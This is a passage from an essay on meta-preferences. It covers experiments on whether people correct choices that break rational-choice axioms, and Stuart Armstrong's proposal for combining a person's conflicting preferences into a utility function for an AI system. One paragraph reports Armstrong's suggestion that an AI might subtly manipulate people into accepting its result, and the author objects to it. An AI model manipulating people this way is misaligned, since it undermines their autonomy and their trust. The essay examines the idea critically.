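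Allais thought the popular answers were reasonable and the principle was wrong. A person can also keep both the principle and the answers and put up with the conflict.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave participants choices that were likely to lead them to violate several principles of rational choice. As Nielsen and Rehbeck describe the study, he then discussed the violations with the participants and let them change their answers. One worry about this method is that people may change their answers out of embarrassment when an expert tells them they have broken a rule.

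In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky offered 29 people choices like Allais's, with imaginary money, and then gave them arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few changed their answers. The sample was small, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that experiments published in 2024 and 2025 repeated the test with real payments and reached a similar result. Participants often stuck to choices that broke the sure-thing principle after reading the case for it.

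Someone who reads Savage's argument and sides with Allais may never have accepted the sure-thing principle, in which case her views are consistent. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about contradictory meta-preferences. To find a conflict within a person, the experimenter has to learn which principles she accepts before showing her what she chose.

### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck did this with 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They offered each participant a series of rules about choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, she could let it make a later choice for her or keep that choice for herself. People generally dislike giving up their choices, so a participant who did so was endorsing the rule fairly strongly. Six of the rules were standard axioms:

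- Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A when A, B and C are available, you choose A when only A and B are.
- Consistency: if you choose A over B once, you always do.
- Dominance: if A gives you a better chance than B of winning more than any given sum, you choose A.
- Independence: if you choose A over B, you also choose a gamble that leads to A or C over one that leads to B or C with the same probabilities.
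- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with something else in both of them does not change your choice.

The last two are closely related to the sure-thing principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck added the opposite of each axiom to check whether people would agree to any rule an experimenter showed them. The opposite of transitivity, for example, picks C over A for anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C. They also added six meaningless rules to make the pairs of opposites harder to spot.

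Each participant then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. Endorsing an axiom evidently did not help participants follow it. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that may be due to chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant every case in which she had broken a rule she had endorsed. She could change her choices between the gambles, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Any of these decisions might determine her payment. The table gives the results in percentages, leaving out the few cases in which people did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

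| Rule | Participants who endorsed it | Violations by those who endorsed it | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
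| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six axioms | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites | about 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people saw that they had broken an axiom they had endorsed, they changed the choice in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and changed neither in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the choices people changed had been mistakes by their own standards. With rules that were the opposite of the axioms, people more often dropped the rule, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to whatever rule they were shown.

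The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of violations in the experiment. Of the 468 violations, 194 were of dominance, and people changed their choices in only 29% of those. Without dominance, the share is about 59%. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose the gambles to induce violations, and they warn against treating the violations as typical of ordinary life.

### Changing neither

The cases in which people kept both a rule and a choice that broke it look like contradictions. The instructions told participants not to select a rule if they thought it would sometimes fail to give them their favourite option. Someone who keeps both therefore seems to want the rule to govern all her choices between gambles and also to want an exception.

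But she may just be tired. Participants had six of these conflicts on average, and at least one had 22. They left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay a dollar to keep a choice for themselves. These participants endorsed more rules and so had more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%, an increase too large to put down to chance.

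Or she may think the rule is good in general but wrong for this gamble. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention this possibility, and other decision theorists find it quite natural. Most people who say "I keep my promises" would break one to take a child to hospital, without feeling that they had contradicted themselves. If she meant the rule that way, her endorsement was underdefined, because it left open what to do in a case like this. We can't tell from Nielsen and Rehbeck's data how many of the 37% were contradicting themselves, how many had endorsed a rule with unstated exceptions, and how many just wanted to finish the experiment.

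Some participants contradicted themselves more clearly by endorsing both an axiom and its opposite. Nobody can follow both rules, because they give opposite instructions for the same pair of gambles. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people the two rules side by side, about 70% dropped exactly one, and nearly nine in ten of those dropped the opposite rule. Most of these contradictions were therefore easy to resolve and probably came from inattention. The same may not be true of Mara, who wants to run her life by her considered judgement and also wants to be spontaneous, because she already sees the conflict and both wishes are reasonable.

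### Doing what the rule says

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using independence as the main axiom. 75% endorsed independence and 25% endorsed the opposite rule. When people broke independence after endorsing it, they changed their choices in 31% of cases, dropped the axiom in 24% and changed neither in 40%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31%, 22% and 41%.

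Online participants were about as willing to change their choices to fit an absurd rule as a sensible one, which makes it harder to interpret a changed choice as a corrected mistake. Some of them may have endorsed the absurd rule without understanding it, since people who scored worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to select it. If so, they also changed their choices to fit a rule they didn't understand.

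The participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average showed no clear tendency either way, changing their choices in 27% of cases and dropping the axiom in 30%. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom.

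Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the quick clicks may reflect a strong preference for following the axiom, or that people may use axioms to settle choices they find difficult. One participant reported that the choices that broke the rules had troubled her most, and that she had switched them all. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that correlations like these are hard to interpret. Still, if revision worked as Savage described, we might have expected the more reflective participants to be keener on the axiom than everyone else, and they were not.

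Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) replicated part of the original result in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reanalysed the laboratory data and ran a new experiment with 451 people that focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirm that people say they want to follow the axioms, but they find evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms, even when prompted.

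That explanation is plausible for independence, which takes most readers a minute or two to understand. It is less plausible for consistency, which only requires giving the same answer to the same question twice. In the original experiment, people changed their choices in 79% of the cases where they violated consistency, but they violated its opposite only seven times, so the comparison may have been too small to show anything.

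If Bayle and colleagues are right about the harder axioms, it is unclear what people were endorsing. Suppose Mara agrees that her helper should follow the independence axiom, but can't recognise a violation when he shows her one. It would be a stretch to say that her agreement shows a meta-preference for independence.

### A different way of asking

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original experiment had made the axioms look too good by comparing them with absurd rules, such as one that deliberately picks the worse gamble. In their own version, run at the University of Bonn in 2022, they left out the absurd rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant". They asked all participants to look again at all their choices, including those that broke no axiom, and showed them the choices relevant to each axiom together. The experiment covered four axioms, and the main sample had 237 people.

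They also displayed the gambles in a way that could give people a reason to break an axiom. In one choice, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and the payments were as follows.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. Gamble A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and B has a 38% chance, so A is slightly better and the dominance axiom requires people to choose it. But in the last column, anyone who chose A gets nothing and sees that B would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose B and not want to be corrected. In an earlier experiment with a similar choice and smaller prizes, 42% of participants chose the worse gamble.

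With these changes, people endorsed the axioms less often. Endorsement of dominance fell only from 90% in Ohio to 83%, but transitivity fell from 83% to 68% and branch independence from 82% to 40%. (The Bonn experiment also had an axiom called consistency, but it required people to treat two gambles alike whenever they offered the same chances of the same prizes, so the two results aren't comparable.) The participants came from a different country, and Herweg and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't be sure what caused the fall. The most likely cause seems to be the way people were asked. If so, many people had no settled view about branch independence until somebody described it to them, and the description largely shaped the view they formed. This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that meta-preferences can be underdefined.

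Herweg and colleagues then classified a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up not endorsing the axiom and still broke it. Among the violations that fit one of these definitions, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. This looks like the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding, and Herweg and colleagues present it that way.

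However, Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at participants who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, while Herweg and colleagues also counted participants who had never endorsed it. They had good reason to include them, because someone who rejects an axiom from the start and keeps breaking it is the clearest example of an intentional violation. But she isn't inconsistent, because her choices agree with her meta-preferences. A helper who wanted to respect both would have no conflict to resolve.

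When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for their version of consistency and 63% for branch independence. Mistakes were clearly more common than intentional violations only for dominance. So even among people who had once accepted an axiom, some resolved the conflict by giving up the axiom and others by changing their choice.

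Another problem is that both experiments measured endorsement in a way that leaves refusals ambiguous. A participant who refuses a choice assistant may disagree with the axiom, or she may agree with it but prefer to choose for herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance. Herweg and colleagues use refusals to identify intentional violations, so they may have misclassified some people who did not object to the axiom and just like making their own decisions.

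### Two to four weeks later

Participants in the studies described so far had little time to think. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They invited some of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned.

The experiment presented students with a decision in two forms that were equivalent according to an axiom. For example, students might choose between two gambles that each unfolded in stages, and elsewhere between the same gambles described by their overall chances. Of the students who took part twice, 26% at first answered that pair inconsistently. Benjamin and colleagues then showed students both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both questions or to choose differently. Students could then change either answer, both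 or neither.

Benjamin and colleagues needed to know how often people change their answers merely because they are asked to reconsider. So in about half of the cases, they asked about answers that already agreed. The students who returned changed 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the answers that conflicted. This is a better check than asking people about absurd rules, because it shows directly that students rarely changed their answers for no reason. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that students may still have taken the question as a hint that their answers ought to agree.

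Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, these students' inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the possible number. Violations of one axiom did not decline. It requires people to ignore things that could have happened but didn't, and the students kept taking such things into account each time they reconsidered. If they had only been trying to please the experimenters, they would presumably have started following this axiom too.

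The experiment is also some evidence that meta-preferences are stable, at least in the short run. Students almost never changed answers that already agreed, and most of the changes they did make were in the same direction. Herweg and colleagues similarly found that people gave the same verdict on an axiom at the beginning and end of a session in about 90% of cases. But none of these experiments covers more than a month, so they don't show whether Mara will still have the same meta-preferences at fifty that she had at thirty.

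### How far up do preferences go?

If a person has preferences about her preferences, she could also have preferences about those, and so on without end. But most people probably have few preferences above the second level. For example, Mara might want cake and wish she didn't. With some effort, we can make sense of a third level, where she wants to be less troubled by that wish. But she probably wouldn't understand if we asked whether she approves of wanting to be less troubled by wishing she didn't want cake.

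The experiments on axioms fit this view, although none set out to test it. Choosing a gamble expresses a first-level preference, and endorsing an axiom expresses a second-level one. When the two conflict, the experimenter in effect asks for a third-level preference about which should give way. Someone with a general answer, such as "always follow the axiom", would treat all her conflicts alike. The Ohio participants changed their choices in 78% of violations of the irrelevant alternatives axiom but only 34% of violations of the independence axiom. In Bonn, about 55% of the participants fitted none of the simple patterns, including anyone who had corrected one violation as a mistake and deliberately stood by another.

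This is suggestive at best. A person might have a general policy of following simple axioms and ignoring complicated ones, or might have a general policy but not see that it applies. The Bonn group also included people whose behaviour was hard to classify for other reasons. But the simplest explanation is that most people decide such conflicts as they come up.

If that's right, consulting a person's meta-preferences will often fail to give a helper the tie-breaker he hoped for. He could ask Mara for one, and she would probably answer. But the Bonn experiment suggests that her answer could depend a good deal on how he described the options, and it would be a little odd to let an opinion she had just formed at his request overrule two wishes she has had for years.

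### What revision can do for a helper

Many people revise towards consistency when someone shows them a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices in 47% of violations, and the returning students at Cornell changed 46% of their conflicting answers. The two experiments used different axioms and methods. For transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, the result holds in Bayle and colleagues' reanalysis. An optimist could conclude that much of the inconsistency in people's preferences is shallow, and that a helper could clear it up by pointing out conflicts and letting people resolve them.

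For simple rules like transitivity I think the optimist is mostly right, but consistency settles less than one might hope. Suppose Mara prefers cake to pie, pie to ice cream, and ice cream to cake. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences:

- If she reverses the last, her order is cake, pie, ice cream.
- If she reverses the first, it is pie, ice cream, cake.
- If she reverses the second, it is ice cream, cake, pie.

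All three orders satisfy transitivity, and each puts a different dessert first. So when Mara revises her preferences to satisfy the axiom, the axiom doesn't determine which dessert she puts first.

The same is true of the preference models. On the choice model, Mara values dessert and orders it. On the statement model, she values going without it but fails to. Both models give her orderly preferences. They differ in what those preferences are, but the axioms restrict only the form of her preferences. So she could endorse all six axioms and correct every violation without giving her helper any reason to favour one model over the other.

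The experiments also don't show that a revised choice is closer to what the person really wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck state this as their key assumption, and defend it by saying that people have more information when they revise than when they first chose. Benjamin and colleagues assume that revised choices are closer to what someone would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. Both assumptions are sensible, but they are normative, so the observed revisions can't establish them. More information doesn't always help. Erna, who leaves the last apple out of politeness, breaks the axiom of irrelevant alternatives. If an experimenter showed her the axiom, she might be embarrassed into taking the apple, and it would be strange to call her good manners a mistake.

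All these experiments also took place in conditions that favour the statement model. The participants were mostly students choosing on a screen between gambles for modest or imaginary sums, and nothing they craved was on offer. They were in much the same frame of mind when they revised their choices as when they first made them, unlike Mara, whose trouble is that her frame of mind changes.

Suppose her helper copies the Ohio experiment. He offers her the rule "What I decide when I'm calm should govern what I order in the evening", and she accepts it. That night she orders cake. He then shows her the rule and the order together and asks which she wants to change. If he asks at three the next afternoon, she will regret the cake and keep the rule, but if he asks at nine in the evening, while the waiter is standing there, she may well drop the rule and keep the cake. Either way, she resolves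 the conflict and would count as consistent in the experiment. If he asks at both times, he will have two resolutions of the same conflict and will need some way to combine them.

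## Can conflicting meta-preferences be combined into one verdict?

Mara gave her helper one answer at three in the afternoon and a different one at nine in the evening. He could weight each answer by how strongly she holds it and calculate a compromise. Between 2018 and 2019, Stuart Armstrong, who had proved the theorems about planners and rewards with Mindermann, turned this idea into a research programme. Its aim is synthesis, building one utility function from a person's many partial and conflicting preferences. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and in Mara's case it works just like a reward function. Armstrong wanted a goal that people could safely give to a powerful AI system. In 2019 he put the chance that synthesis would produce one at 10% or a little more.

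### Collecting the preferences

Since behaviour fits every reward function, Armstrong looks for preferences inside people's heads. When Mara thinks about her evening, she uses a rough mental model that compares a few things and ignores the rest. She thinks that cake would cheer her up, or that she would hate to be the only person at the table without a pudding. Armstrong calls a comparison like this a partial preference. It contrasts two situations that differ in only one respect, and it has a weight that measures how strongly she holds it.

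The theorems concern only behaviour, so they don't rule this out, but Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption he has chosen to make. Someone also has to find out what is in Mara's mental models. No scanner can do that yet, so the helper must rely on what she says when she has no reason to lie.

At any moment Mara has only a few comparisons in mind, so the helper has to ask about the others. If he asks too much, he may create preferences she didn't have before. Armstrong therefore allows only "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions that leave a person in her ordinary frame of mind. The helper may ask Mara whether she would want the tart if Anna were paying, but he may not give her a two-hour seminar on the history of sugar. Armstrong also ignores anything people would say only in extreme circumstances, such as after drugs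 or brain surgery, because people will endorse almost anything in the right circumstances.

The questions all have to concern Mara at about the same time, because her preferences change. Armstrong suggests averaging over a period, but warns that a short period gives momentary urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more room for her views to drift or for someone to manipulate them. If the period is the ten minutes after the waiter arrives, for example, the helper will observe Mara only when she wants cake.

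An earlier version, Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), fills in missing opinions by predicting them. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. She will be against it if she first hears about it in a sentence that begins "lazy people can cheat by", but in favour if the sentence begins "efficient people can optimise by". The AI system therefore predicts how much weight she would give to avoiding liposuction in many possible futures. It excludes futures in which she never considers the question or somebody manipulates her, and averages the rest. Within each future, an opinion counts for 0.1% less each day, so one she holds in two years counts about half as much as one she holds today. If she is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0.8 or 0, the average is 0.4. The result depends on which futures count as free of manipulation,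 and Armstrong calls the definition of manipulation vitally important but admits that he has not finished it.

### Adding them up

Suppose the helper finds just two preferences. Mara likes dessert, with a weight of 0.6, and she wants to give it up, with a weight of 0.7. (Armstrong's own scale runs to 100.) Let R_dessert be 1 if she has dessert every night and 0 if she never has it, and let R_restraint be 0 and 1 in the same two cases. The utility function is a weighted sum,

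U = 0.6 × R_dessert + 0.7 × R_restraint,

and the helper does whatever makes U largest.

Armstrong expects weighted sums to produce compromises, because people's preferences are rarely completely opposed. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. But Mara gets no compromise if every dessert is worth as much to her as the one before, and so is every evening without one. Restraint then has the higher weight every night, so she never eats dessert again. She gets a compromise if each dessert, and each evening without one, is worth a little less than the one before. For example, if she has dessert on a fraction x of nights, with R_dessert = √x and R_restraint = √(1 − x), U is largest when x is about 0.42, or about three nights a week.

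The sum also requires both rewards to be on the same scale, which Mara's two rankings don't provide. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes this problem for comparisons between people. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we can't say from utility functions alone that Alice cares twice as much about coffee over tea as Bob does about beer over vodka. The units of Mara's two rewards are just as arbitrary. If full restraint scored 2 instead of 1, the answer would fall from three desserts a week to about one. Armstrong set the issue aside in 2018 and later proposed using the person's own rate of exchange. The helper would then ask Mara how many desserts an evening of self-control is worth to her, but she may well not know.

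Meta-preferences change the weights. For each of Mara's preferences, Armstrong uses a number to represent how far she, in holding it, endorses each of the others, from −1 for complete rejection to 1 for complete approval. Suppose she thinks, with a weight of 0.25, that passing pleasures should count for less and, in holding this view, completely rejects her liking for dessert. The weight on dessert falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and with the square roots above, she now has dessert about three nights a fortnight. A rejection can't lower a weight below zero, so if Mara decided that she didn't care about sugar, her wish for restraint might disappear, but she wouldn't acquire a wish to eat as much sugar as possible.

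*Full toy model for preference learning* tries this on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot's basic preferences produce a utility function that sometimes gives it credit for leaving an egg on the conveyor belt. This happens because the robot had never compared eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else, so the method gave both groups the same average. The robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter is stronger than its preferences about the belt, so it removes them. Another meta-preference, that eggs and cubes should be treated equally, is too weak to make the preferences fully equal and only brings them closer together.

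The robot then comes across a purple cube, and its preferences don't determine whether to ignore the cube, treat it as partly red or put it in its own bin. Armstrong later worked on this kind of problem, and in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022) he discusses how to extend a goal when the concepts behind it break down, as physicists had to extend old results when they gave up the ether.

Adding scores also seems wrong for some preferences about what sort of person to be. Mara wants to be both disciplined and spontaneous. A life that scores 0.9 for discipline and 0.1 for spontaneity has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 for each, but she might feel that the lopsided life had made her give up part of who she is. For what he calls identity preferences, Armstrong considers a smoothed version of the minimum, in which the lower score matters most. By that measure the balanced life is much better.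 Two designers who agree on every weight might therefore recommend different lives if one adds Mara's scores and the other uses the smoothed minimum.

### Two meta-preferences that reject each other

The method is straightforward when each meta-preference concerns only preferences below it, because the helper can start at the top and work down. But meta-preferences can concern each other. Suppose Mara holds "Trust what I say when calm" with a weight of 0.6 and "Trust what I do" with a weight of 0.5, and each completely rejects the other. Then the helper can't adjust either weight without first adjusting the other.

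Armstrong's 2018 rule is to put the values in some order and work through them. For each one,

adjusted weight = max(0, own weight + sum over earlier values of (their adjusted weight × their endorsement of it)).

The helper does this for every possible order and takes the average. Mara's two meta-preferences have only two orders.

| Order | "Trust what I say when calm" | "Trust what I do" |
|---|---|---|
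| Calm statements first | 0.6 | max(0, 0.5 − 0.6) = 0 |
| Actions first | max(0, 0.6 − 0.5) = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Her calm statements come out ahead, so the helper gives more influence to the statement model than to the choice model.

Now suppose Mara's trust in her calm statements makes her only mildly suspicious of her actions, with an endorsement of −0.4 instead of −1. When calm statements come first, "Trust what I do" keeps a weight of 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.26. Its average rises to 0.38, while the other average stays at 0.35, so the verdict flips. The two averages are equal at an endorsement of −0.5.

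Mara still holds "Trust what I say when calm" more strongly than its rival, but it loses because it rejects the alternative less strongly than its rival does. Perhaps that's fair, since someone who only mildly distrusts her own actions has given her helper some reason to consult them. But the difference between −0.4 and −0.6 now determines which model gets more influence, and it is hard to imagine an interview that could measure it.

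### Why average over orders?

Armstrong tells readers who don't care for mathematics to skip the rule, because "there is no real insight here". The rule does have the advantages of always producing an answer and not favouring any value by considering it first.

An alternative is to look for weights that are consistent with each other. The weight of Mara's calm statements would be 0.6 minus the final weight of her actions, and the weight of her actions would be 0.5 minus the final weight of her calm statements, with a minimum of zero for each. The table compares the two methods, with the weight for calm statements first in each pair.

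| Case | Averaging over orders | Mutually consistent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.6 and 0.5, each rejects the other at −1 | 0.35 and 0.25 | 0.60 and 0 |
| The same, but calm statements reject actions at only −0.4 | 0.35 and 0.38 | 0.17 and 0.43 |
| Weights 0.5 and 0.5, each rejects the other at −1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | Any two weights that add up to 0.5 |

Where both methods give an answer, they agree on which meta-preference gets more weight but not on how much the other gets. In the first case, averaging gives Mara's actions substantial weight, while requiring the weights to be mutually consistent gives them none. In the third case, infinitely many pairs of weights are consistent, so the helper would have to pick one himself. This is a good reason to prefer averaging if he needs an answer, but it doesn't show that weights of 0.35 and 0.25 describe Mara better than 0.60 and 0.

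The average also depends on how the helper counts Mara's values. In the case where the verdict flipped, suppose he splits "Trust what I do" into two values, "Trust what I order" and "Trust what I buy", with a weight of 0.25 each. Each still rejects her calm statements at −1, and her calm statements reject each of them at −0.4. The average is now taken over six orders. It is still 0.35 for her calm statements, but the two values about her actions total only 0.29, down from 0.38, because her calm statements now count against them twice. The verdict flips back, although nothing about Mara has changed.

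Armstrong's later version groups similar preferences before combining them, which would probably rejoin the two halves, but the verdict would then depend on how the grouping works. He hoped machine learning would do the grouping, with some help from the person's meta-preferences. So the helper would need to consult some of Mara's meta-preferences before counting the rest.

### Adequate, not ideal

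Armstrong says that he constructs the utility function, making some arbitrary choices along the way, and he never claims to have discovered what people truly want. He has looked for a method that would discover a uniquely correct utility function and thinks that nobody has such a method, including the moral realists who believe there is something to discover. He prefers a utility function to a looser set of preferences because it is easier to carry over to new situations and because he expects it to be more stable if the system that follows it changes itself.

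He asks only that the result be adequate. By this he means that it must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and that any value or meta-value she holds strongly must have a strong influence on it, unless her other values strongly conflict with that one. He thinks philosophers have tried to do too well, and so produce elegant systems that leave out most of what people care about, or thorough studies of one small problem, such as when to divert a runaway trolley.

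Including all of Mara's preferences in the sum helps protect against disaster. Suppose the helper notices that her dinners end in regret and considers abolishing them. Her wish to see her friends is also in the sum and counts heavily against that plan. If the weights are roughly right, including every preference should prevent most outcomes that Mara would recognize as terrible.

Armstrong also denies that the result is a reflective equilibrium or any other ideal version of a person's preferences. The synthesis does correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes. If a woman dates a man because she wrongly thinks it will make her happy and respected, the synthesis keeps happiness and respect as goals and steers her away from him. But if she is selfish or bigoted, her utility function will reflect that. Philosophers will get tidier utility functions than other people because they care more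 about tidiness.

One of his reasons for caution is that consistency can be easy to achieve. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. She can make the task much easier by dropping one of the two values. If her method stops as soon as her values are consistent, it will never bring the lost value back.

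Some people have preferences about the synthesis itself. A person might want it to discount any preference whose strength varies with the wording of the question. The robot has a preference like this, and it subtracts each weight's standard deviation from that weight's average, so an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 would become 0.2. Such a rule would severely reduce the weights of most of Mara's preferences about dessert.

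Armstrong lets these preferences change the method, but he uses his own default method to combine them. Some default is necessary, because if people's preferences determined every step of their own synthesis, the process might never end, or a preference might increase its own weight by changing the method. The designer also has to choose the default's weight. Suppose Mara wants her considered views to decide everything, and this preference has a weight of 0.3. Her preferences don't determine the default's weight, but the result depends on it. If the default has a weight of 0.9, it keeps three quarters of the influence over the result, and if it has a weight of 0.1, it keeps one quarter.

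Armstrong doubts that this will matter much in practice, because few people have strong views about how to combine preferences. He suspects that those who do mostly want to give one of their ordinary preferences more weight. He may be right about Mara, who would probably care less about the authority of her calm statements if they had favoured cake.

### Preferences about the result

Weighing works badly for people who want the whole result to have a certain form. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and they are drawn to this theory partly because it is so simple. Armstrong has the impression that some of them would strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture containing 0.01% of something else. A weighted sum can't give these people 99.99% of what they want, because even a small addition removes the simplicity. Similarly,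 if Mara wants a single rule about dessert that she never has to think about, having it three nights a week could be worse for her than either extreme.

Armstrong's later version accepts "give extra weight to simple preferences", since that is an instruction about the method, but not "the result should be simple". This avoids mathematical problems but leaves out the main wish of people who care about the result. Armstrong would have the designer consider such wishes separately when designing the method and checking what it produces, so the designer decides how much they count.

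Other preferences affect their own weight. "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference. If it counts in full, it strikes itself out, and once it is out, nothing is left to strike it out. Graded weights help here. Suppose a preference with a weight w endorses itself to a degree e. Its adjusted weight should then satisfy

adjusted weight = w + e × adjusted weight, so adjusted weight = w / (1 − e).

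If a preference's self-endorsement, e, is −1, it ends up with half its original weight, which seems reasonable. But if e is 0.5, self-endorsement alone doubles its weight, and if e is 1, the equation has no solution. In 2018, Armstrong avoided the problem by setting every self-endorsement to zero. This stops preferences from increasing their own weight, but it also ignores people who sincerely want one of their own principles to count for less. He thinks mathematical work on self-reference can probably handle the formal paradoxes.

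Armstrong worries more about ordinary stubbornness. Many people will reject a machine's account of what they really want because it came from a machine. When Mara's helper says she wants dessert three nights a week, she says she doesn't, and she would have objected to two nights as well. Armstrong first suggested that if she would object equally to every answer, the helper may as well ignore her objection, because it gives no reason to choose one answer over another. If she objects more to some answers than to others, the helper can count the difference like any other preference.

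This is sensible as far as it goes, but the helper could also announce nothing and leave her alone, and she might object to that much less. Armstrong later interpreted the objection as being about how people reach the result rather than what the result is, and suggested letting them help build it. Mara might accept three nights a week if she had worked it out herself. Armstrong also suggested that if the result seems safe, the AI system might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. That would be a strange way to treat Mara, who already objects to a machine telling her what to want, and she would have a much stronger objection if she found out.

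Conversely, a person may want the helper's verdict to match her own opinion. For the person who was equally likely to end up with a weight of 0.8 or 0 on avoiding liposuction, the AI system acts on the average of 0.4, so she will disagree with it in either future. It could satisfy her wish for agreement by nudging her towards 0.4. Armstrong sees this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

### Can people be trusted about the method?

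Charlie Steiner likes Armstrong's outline more than most proposals for learning people's values, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) he objects to its reliance on meta-preferences. He writes that people "often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented", so each further layer of meta-reasoning makes him trust an AI system less. He thinks people aren't reliable about how to combine their preferences, though the method would work very well if they were.

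Steiner traces the problem to the one-step hypotheticals. Mara answers each question separately, without remembering the others, so her answers need not fit together. Armstrong relies on her meta-preferences to reconcile them, but he collects those with more isolated questions. At three in the afternoon, Mara might easily say that her strictest self should always win, without picturing her sister's wedding.

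The experiments in Ohio and Bonn support Steiner here, because whether people endorsed an axiom seemed to depend on how the experimenters presented it. The participants were answering simple questions about gambles, and questions about how to weigh parts of oneself are harder.

Armstrong's synthesis partly protects against this, because a weakly held meta-preference does not override a strong ordinary one. But the weights measure how strongly people hold a view, and many people hold foolish views about themselves very strongly. Armstrong has said that where people's meta-preferences seem terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That would probably give better results, but somebody else would have to judge Mara's meta-preferences before the synthesis could use them, and the point of using them was to avoid relying on other people's judgement.

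Steiner would rather have the AI system build an explicit model of the person and use that model to make her preferences fit together. He also suspects that the method has too many hand-made parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, and then much larger models with more computing power did better without them. The comparison works for some parts, such as recognizing which of Mara's remarks are about the same thing, but it is less convincing for the weights. Researchers could tell that the larger models were better because they knew which pictures contained cats, whereas nobody has a list of correctly combined preferences to test a model against.

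### What incoherence costs

It may not be necessary to resolve every conflict. Armstrong prefers to keep people's quirks, and even some of their biases. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence* (2019), he is more afraid of losing a valid preference than of treating a mere bias as a preference. He also thinks the extra complexity does little harm, and compares it to government restrictions on a market, most of which raise costs only slightly.

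Suppose the synthesis wrongly includes a passing superstition as a real preference, and the helper concludes that Mara must never eat at a table by the window. He books a different table, and she hardly notices. If he had instead dismissed her love of long dinners as a bias, she would have lost something important. On these examples, Armstrong is right to lean towards keeping apparent preferences rather than dismissing them as biases.

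In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig make a related argument about people's own decisions. They say there is little evidence that violating rules such as transitivity does people much harm, or that people fail to learn to avoid the harmful violations. They add that sensible rules of behaviour can lead to incoherence. Erna's good manners about the last apple are an example.

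Both arguments are persuasive about isolated quirks, but some inconsistencies are expensive. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of an AI assistant trying to help a gambling addict with circular preferences. These preferences predictably lead him to lose money at the casino, although he otherwise cares about money. An assistant that preserved this inconsistency would be helping him gamble.

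Mara's case is somewhere in between. An occasional dessert that she regrets does her very little harm. But a helper who switched between her two preferences every day, booking restaurants without dessert menus at three and ordering cake at nine, would waste her money and probably annoy her more than a helper who stuck to either one.

### Repairing preferences instead

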